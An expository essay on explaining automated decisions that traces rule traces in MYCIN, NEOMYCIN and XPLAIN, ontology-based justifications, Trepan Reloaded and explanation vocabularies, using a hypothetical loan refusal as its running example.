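MYCIN advised doctors on treating infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how the program stored a "history tree" of each consultation. Each node represented a goal and recorded the question or rules the program had used to pursue it, and why any of those rules had failed.

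In one example, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught an infection in hospital. If the doctor types WHY, the program moves one step up the tree. It prints the goal above, which is to determine the organism's category, and the rule that connects this goal to the question. It lists the conditions of the rule that it has already established: the organism is gram-negative (a result of a laboratory stain), rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Then it prints that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. If the doctor types WHY again, the program moves up another step, from the organism's category to its identity.

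With HOW, the doctor moves down the tree, picking any condition on the list to see what supports it. For the organism's use of oxygen, MYCIN cites another rule. For the stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

MYCIN's programmers built its rules from a library of 60 basic functions and gave each function an English template. The program could therefore translate a new rule into English as soon as someone added it, without anyone having to write an explanation for that rule.

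Alder's program could work in the same way. If the clerk typed WHY when the program prompted for the income, it would print:

> To find out whether the applicant has an adequate income. If her income is at least 30,000, then it is adequate (rule 2).

A second WHY would lead up to the loan:

> I am asking to find out whether to grant the loan. If the applicant has an adequate income and no default in the past 24 months, then grant it (rule 1).

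A refusal needs slightly different treatment, because it results from rules that failed. As Scott and colleagues explain, MYCIN accounted for a conclusion it had not reached by printing what had prevented it from using the rules that lead there. Asked HOW it came to refuse, Alder's program would print:

> Rule 1 could have granted the loan, but the applicant does not have an adequate income.

Another HOW, about her income, would produce:

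> Rule 2 could have established an adequate income, but her income is 28,000. You entered this figure (question 1).

These answers give the factor that American credit law requires, along with the threshold, which the law does not require. They would let an applicant catch a clerk's typing error. They are also faithful, because the program prints the rules and facts it used. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, contrasts this with "canned text", explanations that a programmer writes in advance and attaches to parts of a program. If the programmer later changes the code and forgets to update the text, the explanation no longer matches what the program does.

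A faithful trace can still mislead by omission. Alder's program never checked for a default, because rule 1 had already failed. Suppose the credit bureau wrongly lists one. If the applicant raises her income to 30,000 and reapplies, she will be refused again, for a reason the first trace left out. If the programmer had put the default condition first, she would have learned about the default but not about her income. Both traces would be accurate, and the order of the two conditions determines which one she gets.

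### What the tetracycline rule leaves out

William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, found a more general problem when he built GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students from MYCIN's rules. The rules came from experts and could be printed in English, so he expected to reuse MYCIN's explanations. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983), he reports that he was surprised by how little they helped students.

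His main example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to patients under 8. MYCIN can apply this rule correctly in every case and cite it in every trace. But a student who wonders what age has to do with it will get no help, because the answer isn't in the program. Clancey sets out the missing steps:

1. The drug binds in the child's growing bones.
2. This discolours the teeth, permanently.
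3. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
4. So the doctor should not give the drug.

MYCIN prescribes just as well without these steps, which are the same for every child, but they matter in unusual cases. A doctor who knows that the rule is meant to prevent blackened teeth may deliberately break it and give tetracycline to a child whose infection could be fatal.

The loan applicant is in a similar position. Suppose Alder's credit committee chose the 30,000 threshold because people who earn less usually have too little left after paying rent. An applicant who earns 28,000 and owns her home outright would have a good case for an exception, but she could not learn that from the trace. The trace lets her contest how Alder applied its rule. To contest the rule itself, she needs to know why the committee chose it. Premise 1 of the dependence argument defines a reason as a general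 consideration plus the facts that fall under it, so a reason in that sense is not enough for her to contest the rule.

People in the field call this missing element a justification. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) defines justifications as explanations of why a system's actions are reasonable in terms of the principles of its domain, the subject it deals with. A record of inference steps is not a justification in this sense, although it is in the sense common in AI. The paper compares an expert system to someone who can follow a recipe and bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder does.

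Each of the four steps above has further steps behind it, and it is not obvious how many an explanation should include. Clancey notes that a full account of tetracycline soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. He thinks people are satisfied when an explanation connects with a pattern they already know. Most readers will need no justification beyond "it discolours the teeth", because they already know why that is bad.

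An explanation can satisfy people and still be wrong. Medical students used to learn that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited that explanation. Clancey still considers it a useful memory aid, which is reasonable for students, but a lender could not justify refusing a loan by giving an explanation that only helps people remember the rule.

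The numbers in MYCIN's rules are also hard to interpret. Each conclusion carries a certainty factor, such as 0.8, which is supposed to express how strongly the conditions support it. Clancey found that in rules about causes, this number usually combined how probable a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider it when choosing a treatment. A doctor who reads 0.4 in a trace cannot tell how much of it reflects the probability of the disease and how much reflects the danger of missing it.

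### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey found that MYCIN's rules lacked more than justifications. One rule concerns alcoholic patients with meningitis, and an earlier condition in the same rule requires the patient to be over 17 so that the program doesn't ask whether a child is an alcoholic. This works only because the age condition comes first, but nothing in the program records that the order matters or how the two conditions are related.

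The order of the rules is even harder to explain. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, which is the order in which people entered them. In one consultation it asks whether the patient has had neurosurgery, lives in crowded conditions, drinks heavily, has an ear infection, has lost their spleen or has burns. A doctor who asks why one of these questions comes before another wants to hear about a plan, but often the only reason is that one rule has a lower number.

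Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds. The table applies them to the rule that bacterial meningitis in a patient taking steroids may come from *E. coli* or certain similar bacteria. The loan entries are invented.

| Kind of knowledge | What it is | For the steroids rule | For the loan rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | A plan for the order in which to pursue goals and hypotheses | Look for anything that widens the range of possible causes | Check income first, because a credit report costs money |
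| Structural | Categories through which the plan can pick out particular rules | Taking steroids is one way of being a "compromised host", a patient with weakened defences | Income and savings are both signs that someone can afford to repay |
| Support | The justification of the rule | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection | Borrowers who earn less than 30,000 have often failed to repay |

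Clancey's account of how people understand a rule depends on structural knowledge. He describes a rule that links a low white blood cell count to the same group of bacteria, and explains it by moving up to more general ideas and then down again. A low count is a form of weakened immunity, which makes a patient a compromised host, and a compromised host is vulnerable to bacteria already in the body. MYCIN could ask whether a patient was a compromised host, but this rule went straight from the blood count to the bacteria, and the rule language had no way to record that one condition was a kind or a cause of another. The knowledge base did not even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium, which is the kind of category information that ontologies record.

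The gaps also affected people's control over the system. Clancey (1981) observes in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, an earlier version of the same study, that people who had not written MYCIN's rules found them hard to modify. Anyone could edit a rule in principle, but someone who doesn't know why a condition is there, or why it comes third, cannot easily predict what will go wrong if she removes it.

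### Rationales and proofs

Ten years later, Clancey had changed his mind about what a justification is. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalled that the MYCIN team had originally thought of support knowledge as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He now preferred to call it a design rationale. People can produce any number of rationales for or against a rule as circumstances change, and he thought a useful one should cite what was wrong with the previous version, given how people had used it. He still thought the division into strategy, structure and support was sound.

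Clancey's own example shows that a justification can fit its rule loosely. He gives the age limit for tetracycline as 8 in his 1983 paper and 7 in his 1993 paper. The justification about growing bones fits both equally well, because it explains why there should be a limit for young children but not what the exact age should be.

The same is probably true of most thresholds. Alder's past losses might justify some minimum income but fit 29,000 or 31,000 as well as 30,000, so a credit committee that claims to have proved the case for 30,000 is claiming too much. If the committee recorded that it had raised the figure from 27,000 after a run of defaults, an applicant or a regulator could at least check whether the defaults happened and whether they have stopped.

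Clancey also regretted titling a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He decided that a more accurate title would have described the rules as the team's representations of what three named doctors knew. This correction helps with accountability because it identifies people who can answer questions about the rules.

### Writing the strategy down separately

The first repair was a new version of MYCIN called NEOMYCIN. Clancey and Letsinger, in *NEOMYCIN*, describe how they took apart the mixed contents of the old rules and stored each kind of knowledge on its own. The alcoholism rule shows what this involved:

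- The link between alcoholism and a particular bacterium stayed as a medical rule.
- The fact about age became a separate "screening" rule, which the program can use to avoid a pointless question.
- The progression from infection to meningitis to bacterial meningitis became an explicit hierarchy of diseases.
- The plan for working through the hierarchy became a set of meta-rules, which are rules about what to do next.

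The meta-rules do not mention particular diseases. For example, when two of the diagnoses under consideration differ in some feature of the disease process, such as its location or how it develops, one meta-rule has the program ask a question that would tell them apart. A teacher could give the same advice to a student in any branch of medicine.

Separating the strategy also removed a lot of repetition. MYCIN's designers wanted the program to consider circumstantial evidence even when laboratory evidence was available, but to give it less weight. They never stated this principle, but built it into 40 pairs of rules, with one rule in each pair for patients with laboratory results and one for patients without. A reader would have to compare the pairs to discover it. NEOMYCIN states the principle as a separate rule, which the program can cite and a doctor who disagrees can change in one place.

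Clancey reports that it took many hours of discussion with the original authors to work out what their rules were for. He later noticed that making a vague instruction precise also has drawbacks. An instruction such as "ask a general question before a specific one" applies almost anywhere. If the designers replace it with the exact conditions that make it sensible, for instance that the doctor is in a hurry and the specific finding is rare, the program has to establish those conditions each time. It may also fail to use the instruction in a situation that they did not foresee.

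### Generating the program from its reasons

NEOMYCIN dealt mainly with strategy. Swartout built XPLAIN to supply justifications and tested it on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is slightly too large.

An earlier program, the Digitalis Advisor, could recommend doses and describe its own steps in English. In the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to use it and ask their questions aloud, and he answered them himself. He did no formal analysis, but he noticed three types of question. Some were about method, such as how the program calculated a target, and the Advisor could answer those. Others were about justification, such as why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The third type was about the meaning of terms, as when one user wasn't sure whether kidney function that was abnormal but not changing counted as "stable".

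The Advisor's explanations did badly on the second type. Its explanation of what to do about high calcium was that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added the condition to a list of reasons. The program did take both steps, but the second is bookkeeping, and neither shows how calcium relates to digitalis. Swartout realised that the programmers must have known the connection when they wrote the code, but had left it out because the program could run without it.

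His solution was to have a computer write the program and keep a record of how it did so. XPLAIN's automatic writer draws on two bodies of knowledge. The domain model contains facts about causes, for example that low potassium and high calcium each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, that extra digitalis does the same, and that the result can be a fatal disturbance of the heartbeat. The domain principles are general methods. One of them goes roughly like this:

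- **Goal:** anticipate the toxic effects of a drug.
- **Pattern to look for:** some finding causes a dangerous change that a higher dose of the drug also causes.
- **Method:** if the patient has the finding, reduce the dose; otherwise keep it the same.

The writer starts from the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into smaller goals. When it reaches "anticipate toxicity", it compares the pattern in the principle with the domain model and finds two matches, low potassium and high calcium. It fills in the method once for each match, which gives two specific instructions. It continues until it has broken every goal down into basic operations that the computer can carry out. The resulting tree of goals is the program's derivation, which Swartout calls the refinement structure.

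When a doctor asks why the program needs the patient's potassium level, XPLAIN finds the relevant step in the tree. It prints the goal above that step, then the causal facts that matched the pattern, then the resulting instruction. The doctor reads that low potassium and digitalis increase the same risk, so the program lowers the dose when potassium is low. If she then asks about calcium, the answer is shorter and refers back to potassium, because the program keeps track of what it has already explained.

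A lender could in theory build a loan program like this, with a model of why borrowers fail to repay and a principle for what to do when something makes that more likely. The refusal letter could then explain that a low income leaves too little to cover the repayments. It probably still wouldn't explain the figure of 30,000, because the causal links in XPLAIN's model have no numerical weights, and the system prompts the developer for any that a program needs.

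XPLAIN also complicates premise 2, which requires the actual reason to operate in producing the decision. XPLAIN's writer generates the program once, and the finished program gives advice without using the causal model. The justification therefore accurately explains why the program contains a certain step, but it plays no part when the program recommends a dose. Similarly, the deliberations of Alder's credit committee shaped the rule behind every refusal but are not part of applying it. Premise 2 can cover both cases if "producing" a decision includes producing the rule behind it. XPLAIN's recorded derivation still has an advantage over committee minutes, which may omit the members' real motives. The program was generated from that derivation, so the two agree unless someone later edits the code by hand.

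MYCIN's rules were already explicit and readable, which was enough to give doctors a faithful trace. To explain more, the researchers had to add further explicit knowledge, and each addition helped only with questions about what it covered. NEOMYCIN's meta-rules can explain the order of its questions but not the effect of steroids, while XPLAIN's causal model can justify reducing a dose but does not define "stable". This supports the tradition's claim that reasons have to be written down somewhere. A lender therefore cannot assume that having readable rules amounts to giving its reasons.

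### What auditors found persuasive

This work assumes that users want justifications. *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) tested that assumption in a laboratory with 20 practising auditors, who evaluated the conclusions of a simulated auditing expert system. The system provided a trace of its reasoning, a justification, and an account of its strategy. The study examined how these explanations changed the auditors' beliefs about the conclusions. It found that explanations could make the advice more acceptable, and that justifications were the most effective kind.

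The result fits what Clancey and Swartout had seen informally with medical students. Ye and Johnson expected it to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify, a description that fits lending fairly well.

However, that conclusion rests on only twenty people in one profession, using a simulated system. *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* (Arnold, Clark and colleagues, 2006) names the use of simulated systems as a limitation of the earlier research. It also notes that, according to that research, a user's expertise influences which explanations she chooses. A junior clerk at Alder might want the reasons for the threshold, while a senior officer who helped to set it might only want to know which rule failed.

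A more serious limitation is that the auditors' acceptance doesn't show that they were right to accept the advice. A false justification might have persuaded them just as well, as the story about hungry bacteria persuaded medical students. Testing whether explanations help people notice when a system is wrong requires experiments that include wrong advice.

### Why few developers followed

Swartout and his colleagues later developed his approach into the Explainable Expert System framework. *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, 1998) reports that developers were slow to adopt it. The framework required them to write down abstract knowledge that the system did not need for reaching its conclusions, which they seem to have regarded as a burden. The paper also mentions a popular textbook on expert systems that stresses the importance of explanation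 twice in its introduction and does not discuss it again in the remaining 600 pages.

One alternative that took less work was to leave the expert system alone and have a second program construct an explanation afterwards, by finding a chain of causes that leads from the same data to the same conclusion. Barzilay and colleagues point out that this repeats much of the original reasoning. It also loses the main strength of a trace, because the second program may find a good argument that the expert system never used.

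Barzilay and colleagues proposed a compromise for a program that advises software engineers on security. A specialist in communication designs a second description of the domain, in the terms an expert would use to explain it to other people, and the expert system fills in this description while it reasons. If it recommends a security measure, for example, the description links that measure to an attack and the attack to the data at risk. The explanation therefore draws on facts from the actual run. But the second description plays no part in the reasoning, so a mistake in it could spoil the explanations without changing the recommendations, and checking the recommendations would not reveal it.

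## Ontologies and knowledge graphs as a source of reasons

With an ontology, a lender can use the same definitions for reasoning and for explaining, whereas the security adviser that Barzilay and colleagues proposed does not. An ontology can also hold the category facts that Clancey found missing from MYCIN.

### The loan policy as a set of definitions

Developers often write ontologies in a description logic, a logical language for defining concepts and relating them to one another. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023) divides such an ontology into general statements, such as "every researcher is a person with a PhD title", and facts about individuals, such as "Bob is a researcher".

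Alder's loan policy might look like this, with *a* standing for the applicant:

| | Axiom | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eligible ≡ Applicant ⊓ AdequateEarner ⊓ ¬RecentDefaulter | An eligible person is an applicant who earns enough and is not a recent defaulter |
| 2 | AdequateEarner ≡ ∃income.(≥ 30,000) | To earn enough is to have a yearly income of at least 30,000 |
| 3 | income is functional | Nobody has more than one figure for yearly income |
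| 4 | RecentDefaulter ≡ ∃hasDefault.RecentDefault | A recent defaulter is someone with a default in the past 24 months |
| 5 | RecentCardDefault ⊑ RecentDefault | A recent default on a credit card is a recent default |
| 6 | Applicant(a) | She has applied for a loan |
| 7 | income(a, 28,000) | Her yearly income is 28,000 |
| 8 | worksFor(a, bakery) | She works for the bakery |

A reasoner, an inference engine for this kind of logic, can work out that she is not eligible. Everyone who is eligible earns enough, and she does not, because her only income figure is 28,000.

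Axiom 5 is part of the hierarchy, and because of it a card default counts against an applicant even though the definition of eligibility doesn't mention cards. The reasoner can also add connections that nobody stated. Suppose Alder defines a "prime applicant" as an applicant with an income of at least 50,000 and no recent default. The reasoner will place prime applicants under eligible applicants. If the credit committee later raises the general threshold to 60,000, the reasoner will stop placing them there, and staff can see that an applicant can now be prime without being eligible.

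Axiom 1 needs a logic that includes "not". Confalonieri and Guizzardi note that more expressive logics capture more of what people mean but can make reasoning too slow. EL, a simpler description logic often used for biomedical ontologies, keeps reasoning fast by allowing little more than "and" and "has some", so Alder could not write axiom 1 in it.

### Deleting axioms until the conclusion fails

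The refusal depends on only four of the eight axioms (1, 2, 3 and 7). Together they entail that the applicant is not eligible, meaning that if all four are true, this conclusion must be true too. If any one of them is removed, the other three do not entail it. Researchers call such a minimal set a justification. This is the word's usual sense in AI, since the four axioms do not show why 30,000 is a sensible figure.

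A simple algorithm finds the set:

1. Start with all the axioms.
2. Remove one, and have the reasoner check whether the rest still entail the conclusion.
3. If they do, leave that axiom out for good. If they don't, put it back.
4. Repeat until every axiom has had one turn.

Without axiom 1, nothing connects eligibility with income, so it is put back, as is axiom 2. Without axiom 3, the applicant might have a second income figure of 35,000, so that axiom is put back too. Axiom 7 is also put back, while axioms 4, 5, 6 and 8 are left out.

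Each axiom needs only one check because, in a description logic, adding axioms never cancels a conclusion. If the conclusion does not follow without axiom 1, removing other axioms as well will not restore it, so eight axioms need eight checks. For very large ontologies, tools first cut the ontology down to the part that could affect the conclusion.

The algorithm finds one sufficient set, and there may be others. Suppose the applicant also has a recent card default on file. If the algorithm works down the list, it discards the axioms about income, because the default is enough for a refusal, and the letter will mention only the default. If it works up from the bottom, the letter will mention only her income. The order of conditions also affected the explanation in a rule trace, but here the lender can keep searching until it has every minimal set. In the worst case, the number of sets grows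 exponentially with the number of axioms. A lender in the United States has a reason to find them all, since its notice must include every principal factor.

### A missing record is not proof

Suppose the applicant returns with an income of 31,000 and the credit bureau's database lists no default. The reasoner still cannot conclude that she is eligible. Axiom 1 requires that she is not a recent defaulter, but no axiom establishes this, and she may have a default that nobody has reported. Description logics make this open-world assumption as standard, treating whatever the ontology neither states nor implies as unknown rather than false. The rule engine in the first section made the opposite assumption and would have granted the loan.

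With the axioms above, Alder can prove that some people are ineligible, but never that anyone is eligible. Even the refusal needed axiom 3 to rule out a second income.

Alder has two options. The credit bureau could state that, as of a certain date, the applicant has had no default in the past 24 months, and Alder could add this to the ontology as a fact. The explanation for granting the loan would then cite the bureau's statement, and the bureau could be held accountable if it was wrong. Alternatively, Alder could treat the bureau's list of defaults as complete. That is easier, but it changes the logic, because a late report of a default can now cancel a conclusion that the reasoner has already drawn, and the deletion algorithm relies on this never happening. A minimal set also contains only axioms that are present, while the applicant's eligibility would now depend partly on the absence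 of any recorded default. Alder would have to add a sentence to the explanation saying that it looked for defaults and found none.

Rule-based systems have long handled incomplete information poorly. Ventsias (2026), in *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*, cites this as one reason for a five-year, $7.5 million project to combine ontologies with machine learning, funded by the US Department of Defense.

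### Ontologies beside a learned model

Many lenders use learned models to make decisions, so they have no axioms to cite. Confalonieri and Guizzardi think ontologies can help explain such models in three roles. The first is reference modelling, in which an ontology gives the builders of explanation systems a shared account of users, questions and types of explanation. The second is common-sense reasoning, in which developers link a model's inputs or internal units to defined concepts so that an explanation can use the ontology's information about them. The third is knowledge refinement and complexity management, which covers making an explanation more general or more specific to suit its reader.

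In *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explanations for Neuro-symbolic AI*, a later version of the paper, Confalonieri and Guizzardi describe a different difficulty for each role. Reference models require agreement on what to include and in how much detail. Common-sense reasoning requires someone to match the model's data to the ontology's concepts. Refinement requires researchers to adapt techniques developed for other purposes.

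The 2023 paper illustrates refinement with a model that predicts heart attacks. A doctor reads that the patient has asymptomatic chest pain and an "upsloping" peak segment, and that the risk is 89%. The patient reads that she has high blood pressure and that her risk is high. The program can make this substitution because the example ontology defines high blood pressure as the combination of the two findings. Though only an illustration, this shows how a simplification can go wrong. Neither finding measures blood pressure, so a patient who checked hers at home might find it normal. "Your income is too low" is a safer simplification of "28,000 is less than 30,000" because it follows from the specific statement under a definition that the lender uses.

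### Trepan Reloaded

The best-tested example of the common-sense role builds on Trepan, an algorithm that approximates a neural network with a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a decision. Trepan generates sample cases, records how the network classifies them, and chooses the test with the highest information gain, meaning the one that most reduces uncertainty about the outcome. It repeats this in each branch until almost all the cases there have the same outcome or the tree reaches a size limit.

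Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, changed how the algorithm chooses tests. They expected people to find general concepts easier to understand, so their version, Trepan Reloaded, prefers them. It gives each input an information content (IC), which is higher for more specific concepts:

IC = 1 − log(number of concepts the input covers) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

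In a 13-concept excerpt from the loan ontology, "loan applicant" covers two concepts, itself and the empty concept that the logic places under every concept. Its information content (IC) is therefore 0.73. The algorithm multiplies a test's information gain by 1 − IC, so a test on this concept would keep only 27% of its gain. An input missing from the ontology keeps none, so it can never appear in the tree.

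The researchers trained one network on loan data and another on heart disease data, and extracted small, medium and large trees from each, with and without an ontology. Fidelity is the percentage of cases in which a tree's decision matches the network's.

| | Loans | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the ontology | 28 classes, 65 axioms | 29 classes, 66 axioms |
| Accuracy of the network | 85.98% | 94.65% |
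| Average fidelity, Trepan | 92.73% | 89.23% |
| Average fidelity, Trepan Reloaded | 92.63% | 88.17% |

Then 63 volunteers used the trees online to classify cases, judge statements such as "your level of education affects your eligibility for a loan", compare pairs of trees, and say what a refused applicant could do to qualify. They did the first two tasks more accurately with the ontology-based trees. If the ontology made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about twice in 10,000 experiments. The volunteers were also faster and more confident with these trees, and rated them easier to understand. The ontology-based trees were slightly simpler, but the analysis controlled for complexity, so this does not fully explain the benefit.

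The volunteers were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers, and 28 of them had doctorates, so they probably found the task easier than most loan applicants would. There were also only twelve trees, so the particular inputs in them could account for some of the difference.

The small loan trees in the paper show a more serious problem. The ontology-based tree tests gender first, because gender is a more general concept in the ontology than being married or self-employed. It cannot include credit history or education, because the ontology has no concepts for them. If the network relied on credit history, a refusal letter based on this tree would omit a principal factor. The letter might also suggest sex discrimination even if the network did not discriminate. The volunteers showed that they could read the trees, but not that they understood the network.

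A tree with high fidelity may still not show what led to the network's decisions, because fidelity measures only how often the two agree. On the loan data, trees with and without the ontology matched the network almost equally often, although the ontology changed which inputs appeared in them. The ontology-based trees also gave a different decision from the network for about 7 applicants in 100 on average. This casts doubt on premise 2 of the dependence argument, because the ontology shaped the explanation but the network would have made the same decisions without it.

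### Vocabularies for explanations and norms

Other researchers have built ontologies of explanation itself. The Explanation Ontology describes an explanation in terms of the user (their question and situation), the system (its recommendation and the knowledge behind it) and the interface between them. It distinguishes nine types of explanation, which *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) defines with questions that a healthcare provider might ask. The questions below adapt those examples to loans.

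| Type | What the applicant might ask | What the lender would need |
|---|---|---|
| Trace-based | What steps led to the refusal? | A record of the rules it applied |
| Counterfactual | Would you have agreed if I earned 30,000? | A way to rerun the decision |
| Contrastive | Why a refusal and not a smaller loan? | The conditions for the smaller loan |
| Case-based | How did you decide applications like mine? | Past cases and a measure of similarity |
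| Statistical | How many people on 28,000 repay? | Repayment data |
| Contextual | Did anything matter besides my form? | Circumstances, such as a temporary limit on lending |
| Everyday | Why does income matter at all? | Common-sense knowledge about bills |
| Scientific | What research supports the threshold? | Studies of repayment |
| Simulation-based | What would happen if I took the loan? | A model of a household budget |

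A designer can use the list to see which questions a system cannot answer. Alder's rule covers little beyond the first two rows. Chari and colleagues say that they did not consider how hard each type is to implement, and that everyday explanations need common-sense knowledge that may be difficult to collect. The classification also does not ensure that an explanation is true, so a lender could label an invented repayment rate "statistical" and still satisfy the ontology.

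IEEE 7007 (IEEE, 2021) provides a similar vocabulary for robots. It consists of logical definitions for "ethically driven" robots and automation systems, and is a companion to standards such as IEEE 7001, the transparency scale. *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, 2023) explains the standard's main parts with examples.

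An agent chooses plans whose actions must satisfy norms. For example, a robot that advises rescue teams during floods is obliged to send emergency services to high-risk areas and prohibited from evacuating people to unsafe ones. If the destination of a proposed evacuation is unsafe, a rule marks the prohibition as activated and the evacuation as disabled.

The part on transparency and accountability treats an explanation as a reply to a particular audience's concern. For example, when a head nurse wants to know why a medicine arrived late, a delivery robot selects an explanation plan, which determines what to explain and how. The robot might use its own data to report that another nurse cancelled the order, or outside data to report that the medicine was out of stock. It also gives details of where the information came from, which the next section covers.

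The last part covers violations. A person or program monitoring the robot detects that it has broken a norm, for instance by failing to give a patient her medicine on time. Somebody with authority then assigns responsibility and has to state the grounds, such as a badly assembled component that caused the delay. Under the axioms, nobody can assign this responsibility to an autonomous system acting alone. Houghtaling and colleagues argue that such a system has no legal personality, cannot tell right from wrong and would not feel a sanction.

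This rule helps prevent people from blaming "the algorithm", but the vocabulary is less strict elsewhere. The transparency part makes whoever gives an explanation, which can be the delivery robot, "accountable for" its contents. This is a weaker sense of accountability, since a robot cannot bear the consequences of a decision. The standard leaves the choice of norms and their implementation to others. Houghtaling and colleagues expect better validation only as people build applications with it.

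### The cost of writing knowledge down

The old complaint that expert systems took too long to build because of the knowledge they needed also applies to ontologies. Confalonieri and Guizzardi say that an ontology made for a single dataset gives explanations that fit the problem, but that building one can take too much work when time is short or the system has to scale. Developers can instead map their data to an existing general ontology, such as the one behind DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. People then have to supervise the mapping and correct it by hand, and there is no standard method to follow.

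The ontology needs updating after it is built because the world it describes keeps changing. If shops introduce a new kind of instalment credit, somebody at Alder must decide whether a missed instalment is a default and add an axiom. Until then, a reasoner that treats its list of defaults as complete will not count the missed payments as defaults. Alder would pay for this work, while much of the benefit would go to applicants who want to dispute a refusal. This may help explain why so few firms do it without a legal duty.

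### Who decides what counts as income

Suppose the applicant receives 3,000 a year in housing benefit on top of her wages of 28,000, and she qualifies only if benefits count as income. The minimal set of axioms would not reveal this, because it lists only axioms that are in the ontology, and the problem is a missing one. OWL, the standard ontology language, also cannot add the two amounts. A separate program has to calculate the total before the reasoner can use it, and the reasoner's explanation does not include that calculation.

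Disputes like this are mostly about interests, not logic. The lender, the applicant and the housing charity that advises her may all define income differently, and a formal language does not show which definition is right. *What Comes After the AI Bubble?*, a HackerNoon essay by a consultant on knowledge management, similarly argues that technology is rarely what holds organisations back, and that agreeing on a vocabulary is one of the real challenges.

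Still, an ontology gives the applicant a specific definition to challenge. Once she learns how Alder defines income, she can propose a different axiom, and Alder can work out exactly which past refusals the change would reverse. At Cedar, which uses a trained network, nobody may be able to find which part of the network determines how benefits are treated.

### Following the logic

Confalonieri and Guizzardi concede that an ontology is not automatically easy to understand and may itself need explaining. One method they describe is to identify the things in the world that make a statement true. For "her income is 28,000", these might be twelve payslips from the bakery.

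A short list of axioms can be surprisingly hard to follow. In 2011 Matthew Horridge and colleagues discussed an example from an ontology about films, which amounts to this:

- No person is a film.
- Everything R-rated is a film.
- A thing is R-rated if it has a thriller script or if all its violence levels are high.
- Only films have violence levels.

These statements entail that there are no people. Anything without a violence level counts as having only high ones, since it has none that are not high, so it is R-rated and therefore a film. Anything with a violence level is also a film. Everything is therefore a film, so nothing can be a person. The ontology's developers obviously did not intend this. The minimal set identifies the statements responsible, but the developers still have to work out for themselves how those statements lead to the conclusion.

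Horridge and colleagues tested how difficult such sets are to understand, but their participants already used OWL. The volunteers in the Trepan Reloaded study read decision trees. Neither experiment shows how well an ordinary applicant would understand a list of axioms. An applicant could probably follow the four axioms behind the loan refusal once somebody had turned them into a sentence, but probably not thirty.

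### Drafting ontologies with language models

A common reply to the objection about cost is that language models can now do much of the writing. Zifo (2026), which sells data services to scientific firms, says that manual ontology work in the drug industry can take weeks. It announced a tool that it says speeds up ontology creation by 80%, but the announcement gives no error rate.

Academic researchers are more cautious. Anna Sofia Lippolis and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best of three language models drafted ontologies better than novice engineers, but with some recurring mistakes and varying quality. *Theorem-Grounded Execution Ontologies for Interpretable Machine Reasoning* (Anantharangachar, 2026) reports that a system for mathematical problems built its ontologies reliably, and that most failures came later, when it had to fill in the details of a problem and satisfy the conditions.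 This is preliminary work by one independent researcher. If the pattern holds for lending, a model might define "recent default" well but be bad at establishing whether an applicant has one.

Firm error rates are scarce, and a simple percentage would not be very informative. If a model drafted an ontology of 65 axioms, the size of the one in the loan experiment, and got 64 right, the ontology would be 98% correct. But if the wrong axiom classed student loans as income, it could affect every student who applies.

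A reasoner can catch some of these mistakes. If the ontology also states that student loans are borrowed money and that no borrowed money is income, the reasoner will infer that nothing can be a student loan, and a person can investigate. A reasoner cannot catch an omission, such as a missing concept for credit history, because an incomplete ontology can still be consistent. Language models therefore reduce the work of writing the first draft more than the work of checking it, which still requires somebody who understands lending.

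### Advocates with products to sell

Some of the strongest recent claims for explicit knowledge come from people who earn money from it. TechRadar's *Self-driving cars aren’t the challenge* argues that knowledge-based AI is a "definitive route" to cars that can justify what they do. Its author, an Oxford professor of computer science, co-founded Oxford Semantic Technologies. According to Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI*, Samsung Electronics now owns the company, whose knowledge graph database, RDFox, is part of a new service for showing that self-driving cars obey traffic rules. Zifo sells its drafting tool, and the HackerNoon essayist runs graph technology events and teaches AI courses.

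Their interest is a reason to look closely at what the product would explain, though it doesn't make them wrong. The TechRadar article proposes a layer of explicit rules that checks a car's manoeuvres against traffic law before the car carries them out, while learned models still interpret the camera images. If a rule blocks a turn into a closed road, that rule is the actual reason the car did not turn. If the rules allow the turn, the record shows only that no rule forbade it, and the learned model's reason for choosing it remains unknown.

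The rules also depend on what the learned models detect. The article mentions reports that a self-driving car entered a taped-off crime scene in London. If the car's vision system had missed the tape, the reasoner would have had no fact indicating that the road was closed, and it could have approved the manoeuvre through a complete and valid chain of reasoning.

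## Provenance records and audit trails

When sound reasoning starts from a wrong fact, somebody has to find out where the fact came from. If a clerk types 28,000 instead of 82,000, Alder's rule and its ontology will both produce a valid explanation for a mistaken refusal. An investigator needs to know who entered the figure, when, and which program used it. The provenance of a result is a record of the data, activities and agents that produced it. This record is also an audit trail if it is in time order and lets a third party reconstruct and check what the system did.

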